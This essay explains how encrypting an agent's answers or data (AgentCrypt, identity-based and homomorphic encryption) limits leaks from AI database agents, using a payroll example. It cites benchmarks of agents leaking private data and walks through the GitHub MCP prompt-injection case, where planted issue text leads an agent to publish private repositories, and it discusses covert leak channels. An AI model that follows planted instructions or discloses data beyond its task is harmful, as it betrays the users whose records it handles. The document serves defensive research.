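# Encrypting a database so that a leaky AI agent can still answer permitted questions

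## The problem of answering from private data through an agent that leaks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching a file or sending a message, until it has finished a task. Many are database agents, which turn a question in ordinary English into operations on a database, read the results and write a reply. The asker is the person who asks the question, or another agent acting for that person. Companies already use database agents to analyse their own records, according to *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of the resulting privacy problems.

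The records are often private, and there is no firm guarantee of what a language model will do with them. The model draws each word of its output from a probability distribution that depends on everything it has read so far. A private figure may appear in a reply because it fits the subject, or because somebody planted an instruction in a document the agent read.

In a small example payroll, Alice earns 90,000, Bob 70,000, Charlie 120,000, Dana 80,000 and Evan 65,000. Alice may read her own salary and Bob's, and everyone may know the average, which is 85,000. The database agent should therefore tell Alice Bob's salary but never Charlie's, however she words the request. But it still needs Charlie's salary to compute the average.

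The usual response is to train the agent better or filter what it writes. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from researchers at J.P. Morgan, instead assumes that agents leak. It leaves the agent unchanged and encrypts the database so that the agent can still answer permitted questions. It is not obvious that this can be done. Ordinary encryption makes data useless to anyone without the key, including the agent, and an agent that has the key can leak all of the data.

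### The parties, and what each could learn

Suppose Alice asks what Bob earns. Her employer, the data owner, wrote the permissions and already knows every salary, but it could learn who asks about whom, and employees may want to keep that private. Alice sees the reply, including anything she should not see, and she can rephrase the question and ask again. The database agent sees every row it fetches, which is all five rows if the query is careless.

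The language model inside the agent often runs on the computers of the company that sells it, the model provider. The provider then receives the text that the agent sends to the model, including any salaries. The host, meaning whoever runs the machine that holds the database or the agent, can read that machine's files and memory unless something prevents it. The host can also see which rows the agent accesses and when.

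Alice's question may also pass through other agents, such as a personal assistant and a help desk. These agents can read the messages they relay, which often contain more private data than the task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran 1,000 scenarios in which a coordinating agent hands out work to others, using five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Messages between agents leaked private data in 68.8% of runs, while final outputs did so in 27.2%. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record. The paper counts any private field that the task did not require as a leak, even if it never left the system. This strict standard seems right for a payroll, because logs keep such messages and other people read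 the logs.

### Four places where information escapes

The most obvious place for a leak is the stored data, since a thief can copy the database file or a dishonest host can open it. Data can also leak from the agent's working context, which is the text the language model works from, including the question, the rows it has fetched and its own notes. Lahjouji and Colaco count six channels on which an agent can leak: the queries it constructs, the results it retrieves, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, its memory and its final answer. Most of these carry material into or out of the working context before the agent answers, so a filter on the final answer alone misses many leaks.

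The pattern of queries can reveal information even when the entries are unreadable. A host who sees the agent fetch the third row every time Charlie's manager logs in learns something about that row. Readable queries reveal far more. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) grades what an adversary can work out about a company's private documents from the queries that a research agent exposes. At the mildest grade, the adversary can predict which questions the agent is researching. At the next, it can answer private questions about the documents. At the worst, it can make true statements about them without being asked a question.

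The agent can still leak private data through its answers. Some of these answers are mistakes, as when the agent tells Alice what Charlie earns. But permitted answers can also reveal information. From the average salary and the two salaries she may read, Alice can work out that the other three people earn 265,000 in total.

A design may protect one of these places and leave the others exposed. Encrypting the disk protects the file if someone steals the machine, but the database decrypts each row before the agent reads it, so the working context is as exposed as before. Encrypting the reply so that only Alice can open it prevents the relaying agents from reading it, but the host can still watch the rows.

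### Evidence that agents leak

Karthikeyan and colleagues cite figures for their assumption from *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which collected 493 situations in which passing on some fact would break a legal or social norm. It turned each into a record of an agent that has read the user's calendar, mail or notes and has only a final message left to send. The model under test writes that message. In one case, John wants help with an email to his manager, and his calendar shows that he has been talking to recruiters. No attacker is involved. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%, counting only replies that were of some use to the user; over all replies, the rates were 24.54% and 39.15%. Yet when asked directly whether sharing the fact with that person would be acceptable, GPT-4 answered correctly about 99% of the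 time.

Both models are long out of date, but the problem remains. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks across 11 applications, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It counted a leak whenever at least one protected item reached someone who should not have it.

| Agent (model and the software that runs it) | Tasks completed | Leaked in a single run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
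|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Being good at the task evidently does not make an agent good at keeping data private, and how much a model leaks also depends on the software around it. Agents protected credit-card details much better than personal preferences, with average leak rates of 17.1% and 84.7%.

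These rates are good for comparing agents but poor for estimating how often an agent leaks in ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked, and they did not show the tested agents the rules used to judge them. Refusals can also make a leak rate look low. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) found that GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of their scenarios, but it declined 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

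People do not always agree on what counts as a leak. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 599 people on agents' messages, and pairs of judges agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked. This problem does not arise with the payroll because its permissions are explicit. Encryption requires explicit permissions because it can enforce only rules that somebody has written down.

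In *AskWearables* (November 2026), a study of agents that handle sleep and heart-rate data, however, three frontier models leaked in at most one of 20 runs under any condition. Nearly all the leaks came from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. One leak in 20 would still be a bad record for a payroll database that takes questions every day, so it is still reasonable to assume that even the best agents may leak. The study also gives some support to protecting the data rather than the agent. When a gate released only the minimum of computed data, and so withheld every figure that the test looked for, leaks fell to 1 in 300 runs, compared with 55.0% and 23.7% of runs in the two other conditions. The one remaining "leak" was a number that the model had made up.

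Neither Shao and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues included an attacker, and an attacker changes the picture. On 26 May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs, in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), described how a stranger could make an agent publish private data from GitHub, the site where programmers keep their code. The agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, had a connection to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving language models access to outside tools. The steps were simple:

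1. The attacker files an issue, which is a public bug report, on one of the user's public projects. Its text asks for more information about the project's author and adds that the author does not care about privacy.
2. The user asks the agent to look through the open issues.
3. The agent reads the planted text, follows it, and fetches material from the user's private projects.
4. The agent writes that material into a proposed change to the public project, where anyone can read it.

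The leaked data included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America, and a salary. Invariant Labs, which sells tools against such attacks, ran this demonstration on accounts prepared for the purpose, with no outside victim, but the mechanism is not in doubt. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* pointed out that the attack used no bug in the connecting software; the agent reached the private projects because it worked with the user's own account. Willison (2025), in the blog post *GitHub MCP Exploited*, blamed the fact that a single package combined private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out, and admitted to not knowing the best fix. That August, GitHub (2025) began scanning agents' tool calls on public projects for credentials such as access tokens, but a scanner of that kind is not designed to catch a salary.

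Every access check in this case passed, because the user was entitled to read the private projects and the agent was acting for the user. The harm came from what the agent did with the text after fetching it.

### Keys, ciphertexts and the use of chance

Encryption scrambles data with a key, a long number, so that only someone with the right key can restore it. The readable original is called the plaintext and the scrambled form the ciphertext. In symmetric encryption, the older kind, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts. In public-key encryption, Alice has two keys, a public key *pk* that she publishes and a private key *sk* that she keeps to herself. Anyone can compute a ciphertext *c* = Enc(*pk*, *m*) from a message *m*, but only Alice can recover *m* = Dec(*sk*, *c*). Her employer can send her Bob's salary encrypted this way through any number of relaying agents without first sharing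 a secret with her.

Whether encryption is deterministic or randomised matters a great deal for databases. Deterministic encryption always turns the same plaintext, under the same key, into the same ciphertext. Randomised encryption mixes in a fresh random value each time, so two encryptions of 70,000 look unrelated, although both decrypt to 70,000.

Suppose the employer encrypts the payroll deterministically under a public key, and a thief copies the encrypted result. The thief guesses that salaries are round thousands between 50,000 and 150,000, which leaves 101 candidates. The thief then encrypts each candidate with the public key and looks for matches. This reveals all five salaries without the private key. Randomised encryption prevents this attack because the thief's encryption of 120,000 will not match the one in Charlie's row.

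Cryptographers define the requirement precisely with a game. An attacker who knows the public key picks two messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁. A referee tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker must then guess which message was encrypted. The encryption is secure in this sense if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly with probability noticeably above 1/2. Deterministic public-key encryption fails this test because the attacker can encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext.

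People still use deterministic encryption because matching ciphertexts let a host search the data without decrypting it. The host can sort the ciphertexts and find the rows that equal a given value almost as fast as in an ordinary database. With good randomised encryption, neither the host nor the thief can match ciphertexts in this way.

### Comparison with an ideal party

The guessing game tests the encryption of a single message, but a whole system that includes an agent needs a broader test. The standard one compares the real system with an imaginary party that everyone can trust. Karthikeyan and colleagues define this party as holding a database *D* and a list *I* of the entries that the asker may read. When asked for entry *i*, it returns *D*[*i*] if *i* is on the list and refuses otherwise. Alice's list contains her own entry and Bob's, so the party refuses her requests for Charlie's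 entry however she words them.

The real system counts as secure if an attacker who watches it learns no more than the ideal party would have revealed. To prove this, cryptographers construct a simulator, a program that can query only the ideal party and must imitate everything the attacker would see in the real system. If no efficient test can distinguish the imitation from the real messages, those messages contain no usable trace of Charlie's 120,000, because the simulator produced its imitation without access to that number.

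*AgentCrypt* assumes a powerful attacker that chooses what the agent reads first and the random numbers the language model uses to pick its words, so that the model does the worst it can. The attacker cannot control the wrapper, the ordinary fixed software around the model that checks and encrypts what goes out. Karthikeyan and colleagues give two reasons for preferring such a proof to a leak rate. An imperfect score on a set of known attacks means that a known attack sometimes works, and even a perfect score does not measure resistance to an attack designed for this particular system. The GitHub case supports the second reason, since its planted text was ordinary English written for one tool.

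The test covers privacy but not correctness, so a system that refuses every request would pass. It also covers only what the proof allows the attacker to see, so a proof about the messages Alice receives does not protect against a host who watches the rows. Finally, the test assumes that the ideal party's own answers are harmless. Karthikeyan and colleagues apply the intersection rule to results computed from several entries, under which only people allowed to read all of those entries may read the result. This rule would bar Alice from the average, because Charlie's, Dana's and Evan's salaries went into it. The employer therefore has to permit the average separately, and the test does not cover what anyone can deduce from that average, 85,000.

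### Four designs and three disputes

One design lets the database agent read the salaries in plaintext and has a wrapper encrypt each answer for the people entitled to it. Another keeps the payroll encrypted throughout and uses fully homomorphic encryption to compute the average on the ciphertexts. In a third, the data owner issues a special key or search token for each approved question, which lets its holder get that answer but not decrypt the data in general. The last leaves the data readable and relies on fixed rules around the agent, sometimes supported by protected hardware, to keep private values from reaching the wrong person.

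Advocates of these designs disagree about whether an agent can do useful work on database entries it cannot read, and about how much an observer can reconstruct from the pattern of queries when every entry is encrypted. They also do not agree on what a user may learn by combining permitted answers. Encryption does not prevent this kind of inference, and differential privacy limits it only by adding noise to the answers.

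## Encrypting each answer for the people allowed to read it

In *AgentCrypt*, the language model interprets the question and chooses which data to fetch, but it does not control who can read the result. A wrapper around the model encrypts the result, using the data's labels to choose the key. If the agent fetches the wrong row or follows an instruction planted by a stranger, the wrong person receives a ciphertext they cannot decrypt.

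This division of work makes sense because permissions are exact. Ordinary software can check a list to find out whether Alice may read Bob's salary, and it gets the same answer every time. Language models are less reliable. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), a study of whether models can enforce permissions, cites an earlier benchmark on which GPT-4.1 struggled to follow several access rules at once. The newer Claude Opus 5 still leaked in about a third of runs in the office tests of October 2026. Karthikeyan and colleagues consider any rate above zero unacceptable in regulated work. Even a 1% error rate on permissions would mean two leaks a day for an agent that answers 200 payroll questions daily.

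Fixed software can also control an agent without encrypting anything. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, let the agent propose actions while a gateway outside it decides which ones go ahead. They replayed the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that read planted instructions, and the gateway blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that involved a side effect, such as sending a message. It left 91 of 97 legitimate tasks unaffected. But a gateway like this has to recognise a bad action to stop it, which *AgentCrypt*'s wrapper doesn't need to do because it encrypts every answer, honest or malicious.

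Filters also cannot hide an answer from the agents that relay it. In an example from Karthikeyan and colleagues, one agent needs a loan applicant's credit score from another, and three more agents pass messages between them. Those three must receive the message to send it on, so only encryption at the source can keep the score from them.

### Using a name or role as a public key

With ordinary public-key encryption, the wrapper would need to look up a public key for every person entitled to read an item. Identity-based encryption avoids this by letting any string of text serve as a public key, such as an email address or a job title. It consists of four algorithms:

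- **Setup**(λ) produces a master public key *mpk*, which everyone may know, and a master secret key *msk*. The number λ sets how hard the encryption is to break.
- **Extract**(*msk*, ID) produces the private key *sk* for the identity ID.
- **Encrypt**(*mpk*, ID, *m*) turns a message *m* into a ciphertext *c* for that identity.
- **Decrypt**(*sk*, *c*) recovers *m*, or returns an error if the key is the wrong one.

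In *AgentCrypt* the identity is a policy or role. If it were the phrase "may read Bob's salary", Alice and Bob would both hold the private key for that phrase.

Karthikeyan and colleagues use a scheme devised by Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin, which lets anyone encrypt to a phrase before a key for it exists. The scheme relies on points on an elliptic curve and on a function *e*, called a pairing, that takes two points and satisfies *e*(*aP*, *bQ*) = *e*(*P*, *Q*)^(*ab*) for any whole numbers *a* and *b*. The key authority picks a secret number *s*, the master secret key, and publishes a point *P* together with *sP*. A public function turns the phrase, or identity, into another point, *Q*. The private key for that identity is *sQ*, which only the authority can compute.

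To encrypt, the sender picks a fresh random number *r*, computes *e*(*Q*, *sP*)^*r*, and uses the result to mask the message. The sender then sends the masked message with *rP*. The holder of the private key computes *e*(*sQ*, *rP*). Both expressions equal *e*(*Q*, *P*)^(*rs*), so the holder can remove the mask. Everyone else sees *Q*, *sP* and *rP*, but nobody knows a practical way to compute the mask from these. Because *r* is new each time, the encryption is randomised, and a thief cannot find a salary by encrypting guesses.

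### Retrieving a single salary

Karthikeyan and colleagues number their arrangements by level. Level 1 has no protection and suits only public information. Level 2 handles retrieval, and every cell of the database carries a policy tag, a label that says who may read it. Suppose that each employee on the payroll may read their own salary, as well as what Alice may read of Bob's. The tags are then as follows:

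| Salary | Amount | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 90,000 | Alice |
| Bob's | 70,000 | Alice, Bob |
| Charlie's | 120,000 | Charlie |
| Dana's | 80,000 | Dana |
| Evan's | 65,000 | Evan |

When Alice asks what Bob earns, the system works like this:

1. Alice's own agent passes her question to the database agent.
2. The database agent looks at the column headings and the list of names, works out that it needs the salary cell in Bob's row, and calls a tool that fetches and encrypts.
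3. The tool reads 70,000 and the tag beside it, encrypts the number under that tag, and returns only the ciphertext.
4. The database agent sends the ciphertext to Alice's agent.
5. Alice's agent decrypts it with her private key for the tag.

The database agent cannot leak the salary because it never reads it. It needs only the headings and names, which this design leaves readable.

Karthikeyan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example. A human-resources agent tells an assistant agent to send an employee's salary to his manager, but confuses Aron with Aaron. The assistant fetches Aaron's salary. The tool encrypts it for Aaron's manager, so Aron's manager cannot open it.

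The example works because the two men have different managers. If they had the same manager, she would open Aaron's salary and take it for Aron's. She is allowed to read both, so nothing would leak, but she would have the wrong number without knowing it. Likewise, if Alice asks for Bob's salary and the agent fetches Alice's own, she sees 90,000 and may think it is Bob's. The tool could prevent this by encrypting the employee's name along with the number.

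The agent at Alice's end is another weak point. In the versions that Karthikeyan and colleagues tested, the user gives a private key to an agent, which decrypts the answer and writes the reply. That agent then has Bob's salary in its context and could leak it. CipherStash, a company that sells database encryption, offers a similar design in which a person's proven identity determines what they can decrypt. In *Whose query is this?*, a post on the company's blog, Brewer describes a value that stays encrypted as it passes through the agent and is decrypted only in the user's own session. This is safer than giving the agent the key. Brewer concedes that an agent acting for one customer can still leak that customer's data to an attacker who steers it, but the encryption limits the damage to what that customer may read.

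### Computing on several salaries

At Level 3, the agent reads the data in plaintext and can compute on it. It can fetch all five salaries and do arithmetic on them or reason about them. The wrapper tracks what has gone into the model and encrypts what comes out. By default it applies the intersection rule, so only people who may read every input can read the result.

Karthikeyan and colleagues justify the rule with an example. Alice asks for her own salary if Charlie earns over 100,000, and for Bob's salary otherwise. Charlie earns 120,000, so the agent returns Alice's salary, 90,000. A wrapper that chose who could read the answer based only on the number returned would encrypt it for Alice. When she decrypts it and finds 90,000 instead of Bob's 70,000, she learns that Charlie earns more than 100,000. She can repeat the question with different thresholds, and if she knows that he earns a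 whole number of thousands between 50,000 and 150,000, seven such questions are enough to find his exact salary, even though she is allowed to read every number she receives.

The intersection rule stops this. The result depends on three salaries, so only someone listed on Alice's, Bob's and Charlie's tags can read it, and nobody on this payroll is on all three. Alice therefore receives a ciphertext she cannot open, whichever salary it contains.

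In practice, the wrapper joins the policies into one longer identity, of the form "PolicyA AND PolicyB", and encrypts the answer to that identity. For the trick question, it must join all three people's policies. If it included only the policies of Charlie and the person whose salary the agent returned, and Alice could see the identity, she would know whose salary it was without decrypting the answer.

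Each combination of policies needs its own private key, which the key authority should give only to people who satisfy every part. Five tags allow 26 combinations of two or more, and 20 tags allow over a million, although the authority can make each key only when someone needs it. Attribute-based encryption, which grew out of a 2005 paper by Amit Sahai and Brent Waters, is a neater solution. In the form most relevant here, the sender writes a rule into the ciphertext, such as "manager and payroll department", and each person has a single key that lists their attributes. The key opens every ciphertext whose rule those attributes satisfy, and a manager and a payroll clerk cannot combine their keys to open something that neither could open alone. Ali and colleagues name this kind of encryption as a possible extension of their system, but they did not build or test it.

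The main difficulty with the intersection rule is how much it hides, and a better key system would not solve that. Neither Alice nor anyone else can read the average, because nobody's name is on all five tags. Adding a payroll manager to every tag would let the manager read it, but Alice still couldn't.

*AgentCrypt* therefore adds pre-approved tools. Each is a fixed program that computes one function and attaches its own policy to the output. An averaging tool could read the five salaries, return 85,000 and tag it as readable by all staff. The agent can then use that output like any other data. If Alice asks how far Bob's salary is from the average, the answer is −15,000. That answer depends on his salary, which Alice and Bob may read, and on the average, which everyone may read. Alice and Bob can open it under the intersection rule.

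The tool has to do the arithmetic itself. If the model could label any number an average, it could give that label to Charlie's salary. The tool must also choose the rows itself. In a test of a related design, Karthikeyan and colleagues found that the model sometimes picked the wrong part of the right table. In one typical case, a request for the average of a whole column mentioned a user's ID, and the model selected only that user's row. If a payroll tool accepted a selection like that and tagged the result for all staff, it would reveal that person's salary, since the average of one salary is the salary itself. Even a tool that always averages the whole payroll can reveal a new employee's salary to someone who compares its answers before and after that employee joins.

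### After the agent has read Charlie's salary

The trick question also works in two steps. Suppose Alice's first question makes the agent read Charlie's salary, and the wrapper gives her a ciphertext she cannot open. She then asks the agent to fetch her own salary if the one it read earlier was over 100,000, and Bob's if it was not. The second request fetches only one cell, which Alice may read. If the wrapper checked only that cell, it would encrypt the answer for her, and she would learn whether Charlie's salary is over 100,000.

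The wrapper must therefore count Charlie's salary as an input to everything the agent produces while that number is in its working context, even answers that look unrelated. Nobody can tell from the text of an answer whether an earlier number influenced it, and an attacker who controls the model could hide the number in its choice of words. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe a wrapper that tracks all of the model's inputs, which protects against this attack if the wrapper keeps its record for as long as the context lasts.

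This safety also blocks answers that should be permitted. Once the agent has read the whole payroll, Alice can no longer open its answer to a question about her own salary, because everything the agent writes now counts as depending on data about Charlie, Dana and Evan. The operator can start a new context for each question, but then the agent loses the conversation, and any notes it keeps between sessions need tags too. The operator can also give retrieval and computation to separate agents, so that the one that answers simple questions never reads a salary. Restrictions that grow over a session are a familiar problem in information-flow control, where software tracks private data through a program.

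Even when the text is encrypted, an agent can leak information through the length of its reply, which encryption does not usually hide. An agent that has read Charlie's salary could write a long reply if the salary is high and a short one if it is low. It could also reply in one case and stay silent in the other. The wrapper therefore has to send replies of a standard length, and it must not let the agent choose whether Alice receives one.

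### Three accounts of the conditional question

Karthikeyan and colleagues give three different accounts of how their system handles the question about Charlie. In the main account, the agent reads all the salaries it needs, and the wrapper encrypts the result under the intersection of those salaries' policies. In the second, the system refuses to fetch Charlie's salary because Alice is not allowed to read it. In the third, the agent computes the answer and the wrapper blocks it.

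Alice learns nothing about Charlie in any of these cases, but encrypting the result is the most useful, because someone allowed to read all three salaries can ask the same question and decrypt the answer. However, it leaves Charlie's salary in the agent's context, which affects later questions as just described.

Refusing to fetch the salary keeps it out of the agent's context. This is also the closest match to the ideal party in the security proof, which would refuse the request too. But an agent that works for Alice could then compute only on her salary and Bob's, and any other computation would have to go through a pre-approved tool. Level 3 would then offer little more than Level 2 plus basic arithmetic.

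Blocking the output combines the drawbacks, since the agent has already read the salary and nobody gets an answer. The wrapper must also decide whether to block based on which data the agent read, not on the result. If it blocked the answer only when Charlie earned more than 100,000, Alice would learn from the block that he did.

For a payroll, combining refusal at retrieval with a few approved tools seems best. Most questions are about either one salary or a standard statistic, and the agent doesn't need to read Charlie's salary to answer either.

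### An attacker who controls the model but not the wrapper

The proof compares the real system with the ideal party and gives the attacker as much control over the model as possible. Karthikeyan and colleagues write the model's behaviour as a function π̂(*x*, *w*, *r*), where *x* is what the agent observes, *w* is its internal state and *r* is the string of random bits it uses to pick its words. These three inputs determine the agent's next action. The proof lets the attacker supply *r*, which would normally be random.

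The attacker first chooses the list *I* of entries that it may read and receives those entries. It then writes the agent's input *x* and supplies new random bits at each of the agent's steps, until the agent returns an answer *y*. In the ideal version, a simulator runs the same agent but must ask the ideal party for each entry the agent tries to fetch. The system is secure if no efficient test can tell the two versions apart with an advantage of 2^(−λ) or more. For a λ of 128, this threshold is less than one in 10^38.

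An attacker who controls *r* has near-total control over the model, because a model that samples its words gives at least a small probability to very many continuations. The attacker can pick one that spells out Charlie's salary, in code if necessary, but cannot skip the encryption. That step is the same for every value of *r* and adds its own randomness, which the attacker does not choose.

Cryptographers call this kind of attacker semi-malicious because it follows the prescribed steps but chooses its own random numbers. Karthikeyan and colleagues do not consider an attacker who controls the whole database agent, because at Level 3 the agent has the full database in plaintext, and if the attacker controlled the wrapper as well, nothing would protect the data. The formal comparison also covers only the agent's answer, not how long the agent took to produce it.

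### What the experiments measured

To test the system, Karthikeyan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for situations in which American or European privacy law might matter, such as school grades, medical records and bank accounts. GPT-4o also wrote the programs that generated the synthetic databases, and the researchers checked the results by hand. In one database of employees, everyone could see names and job titles, but only an employee and the managers above them could see that employee's pay. When a user asked for every salary, the system returned them encrypted, and the user could decrypt only those of their direct reports.

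Over 914 scenarios, the agents did the right thing in 84.14% of cases, and privacy held in all of them. The total of 914 is less impressive than it looks. It counts one set of 144 scenarios four times, because the researchers ran the same questions with the agents arranged in different ways. The other 338 are attack scenarios, which include attempts at impersonation and planted instructions. The average for the repeated set in this table follows from the other figures:

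| Scenarios | Number counted | Correct | Privacy held |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of 144, counted four times | 576 | about 96% | 100% |
| Attack scenarios | 338 | about 63% | 100% |
| All | 914 | 84.14% | 100% |

If the repeated set counts only once, there are 482 different scenarios and the share of correct results falls to about 73%. The 96% is also generous because Karthikeyan and colleagues defined success narrowly for some of those runs. In one arrangement, they ignored errors in choosing the data or the tool and checked only whether the encrypted answer was meant for the right person.

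In two others, they checked whether the agents chose the right database. When two agents each had half of the databases, they chose the wrong one in about 8% of scenarios. The first agent, which had a database of clinical trials, answered questions about patients' allergies that it should have passed to the second. Adding column headings to the prompt fixed the medical cases but not the financial ones, where the databases had similar titles and columns. When each agent had half of the rows of every database, the error rate was 6.2%.

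Some errors came from ambiguous questions. One table had both an EMP001 and an EMPLOYEE001, and a request for the salary of "employee 001" returned the salary of whichever came first.

The privacy result follows largely from the design. The test counts a failure when someone reads data that its policy does not allow them to read. The wrapper encrypts all data under its policy, and users have keys only for the data they are allowed to read. No choice the model makes can therefore produce a failure, and a weaker model would also have scored 100%. The experiment does show that the software works as described, which a programming error could have prevented, but it adds little evidence that the system would withstand a clever attack. Taken alone, zero failures in 482 varied scenarios would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. The claim of complete protection therefore depends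 on the proof and its assumptions.

In one of the arrangements, the model does make the decision. Karthikeyan and colleagues put a compliance agent between the user's agent and the database agent and told it to refuse requests for another person's data and requests that would reveal how someone ranks, such as who scored lowest. It did well at refusing direct requests for another person's data, but it let through questions that asked for the ID of the highest or lowest person, although its instructions named these as violations.

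The researchers still counted privacy as preserved in every case. This is right by the encryption's standard, because the wrapper handled each answer according to its policy. Whether an employer would be satisfied depends on that policy. If Alice asks who earns the most, the answer "Charlie" depends on all five salaries, so she cannot open it under the intersection rule. But she could open it if it came from an approved tool with a policy of "all staff". The compliance agent was supposed to catch this, but the employer needs to build the restriction into the tool instead.

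### Wrong tags, lost keys and a wrapper that everyone must trust

A wrong tag undoes the protection. If a clerk tags Charlie's salary for all staff, the wrapper will follow the tag and encrypt it so that all staff can read it. Karthikeyan and colleagues promise protection only for tagged data and acknowledge that technical guarantees cannot make up for incorrect labels. They suggest that language models might one day help to tag data that has no existing policy, but they call this an open problem. Using language models for tagging would also bring back the unreliability the wrapper is meant to remove.

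A missing tag is easier to deal with than a wrong one, because software can detect it. The researchers tested 120 queries with missing tags. The safe default is to refuse the request, or to encrypt the cell for an administrator who can add the tag. A payroll has few columns and a clear list of who reports to whom, so an employer can check its tags fairly easily. Tags are much harder to check in a store of emails, where a salary may appear in the middle of a paragraph.

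Someone also has to hold the master secret key, which can create any private key and so give access to every answer. For the payroll, the employer could hold it, since the employer knows the salaries anyway. Two companies that share a database would find it harder to agree on a holder. Private keys also don't expire, so if Alice stops managing Bob, her old key still opens everything encrypted under that tag. One remedy is to put the month into the identity, as in "may read Bob's salary, December 2026", so that she needs a new key every month and the employer can decline to issue it. Karthikeyan and colleagues leave all this to a separate key management system, as is normal in cryptographic work, but an employer would have to build or buy one.

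The biggest assumption is that the agent cannot bypass the wrapper. Karthikeyan and colleagues state that it cannot, but whether that is true depends on how the operator installs the system. An agent that reads salaries in plaintext and has its own connection to an email account can send them out without passing through the wrapper, much as the agent in the GitHub case wrote private material into a public project. To prevent this, according to Ali and colleagues, the agent must hold no passwords or access tokens for its tools, the gateway must add them only after it has approved an action, and every outgoing connection must go through the gateway.

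Trusting a wrapper is still much better than trusting a model. A wrapper can be a short program that does the same thing every time, so people can read it, test it and perhaps prove it correct. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model.

But no wrapper on the agent's output can protect data from the model provider, which receives whatever the model reads. At Level 3 that includes every salary the agent fetches. At Level 2 the database agent's model receives only ciphertexts, but if Alice's own agent decrypts Bob's salary to write the reply, the provider of that agent's model receives the salary in plaintext.

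### From four levels to three

The 2025 version of *AgentCrypt* for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had a stronger answer to that problem. At the fourth of its four levels, the agent computed on encrypted data with methods such as fully homomorphic encryption. The current version has only three levels. Karthikeyan and colleagues posted the paper to a public archive of cryptography research in December 2025 and had revised it five times by May 2026, with new levels and new security definitions.

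The revision also gave the model less to do. In the four-level version, the user's agent used a description of the user's role to work out who should receive the encrypted answer. In one form of Level 2, the database agent checked whether the asker had permission before sending anything. Now the wrapper takes the recipient from the policy on the data, which fits the central idea much better.

Encrypted computation is optional in Level 3. The standard form needs only identity-based encryption, applied to the final answer, and the agent works on plaintext at ordinary speed. An operator can add fully homomorphic encryption for columns that are too sensitive for the agent to read, or that regulations forbid it to see. The agent then combines readable and encrypted data in the same calculation and converts the encrypted result into a form that the asker's key can open.

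## Computing on data that stays encrypted

A wrapper protects the agent's output, but the agent, its host and the model provider can still read every salary that goes in. The surest way to prevent this is to give them only ciphertexts. The agent then cannot leak Charlie's salary, whatever instructions a stranger plants, and a provider that logs everything it receives stores only ciphertexts. Averaging ciphertexts for one question also leaves the agent with no salary information that could influence its later replies.

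The hard part is computing useful results from numbers that nobody handling them can read. Cryptographers posed this problem in 1978 and solved it in 2009.

### The loan company's data bank

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978), in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, imagined a small loan company that keeps its records on a rented computer. The company does not trust the programmers who run the machine, so it encrypts everything and decrypts only at its own office. But it wants to know the average loan size, next month's income from payments, and how many loans exceed $5,000.

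The company could buy its own computer, or fetch all the data and do the calculations at its office. It could persuade the rented computer's owner to install a processor that decrypts data only inside a sealed part of the chip, much like today's enclaves. Or it could find a form of encryption that lets the rented computer work directly on the ciphertexts, which Rivest and colleagues called a privacy homomorphism. If the computer combines the ciphertexts of 70,000 and 90,000 in the right way, the result decrypts to their sum, 160,000.

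The basic form of RSA, the public-key method that Rivest and Adleman had recently devised with Adi Shamir, already allowed multiplication on encrypted data. It encrypts *x* as *x*^*e* mod *n*. Since *x*^*e* × *y*^*e* = (*xy*)^*e*, multiplying two ciphertexts gives the ciphertext of the product. But this encryption is deterministic, so a thief can find salaries by encrypting guesses and comparing the results with the stolen ciphertexts.

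Another of their examples could both add and multiply. It stored each number as two remainders, from division by the secret primes *p* and *q*. Alice could break it if she knew two salaries and saw the stored file. Suppose *p* is 1,009, and she knows that she earns 90,000 and Bob earns 70,000. Their first remainders in the file are 199 and 379, so *p* must divide both 90,000 − 199 = 89,801 and 70,000 − 379 = 69,621. Their greatest common divisor is 1,009. She can find *q* the same way and then read everyone's salary.

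In the discussion printed with the paper, the computer scientist Michael Rabin raised this kind of attack, in which the attacker already knows part of the data. Rivest agreed that it made all the examples unsatisfactory. In *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, Brickell and Yacobi later broke all four of the earlier paper's additive schemes, two of them using only the ciphertexts.

The paper's warning about comparisons has held up better than its examples. Suppose the host can encrypt numbers of its choice and see which of two encrypted numbers is larger. It compares Charlie's salary with 131,072 and learns that he earns less. Four more comparisons show that he earns more than 65,536, 98,304 and 114,688, but less than 122,880. Each comparison halves the range, so 18 are enough to find any salary below 262,144 (2^18). Stronger encryption does not help, because the host never needs to decrypt anything.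 The loan company's question about loans over $5,000 requires a comparison with a chosen constant, so a privacy homomorphism could not safely answer it.

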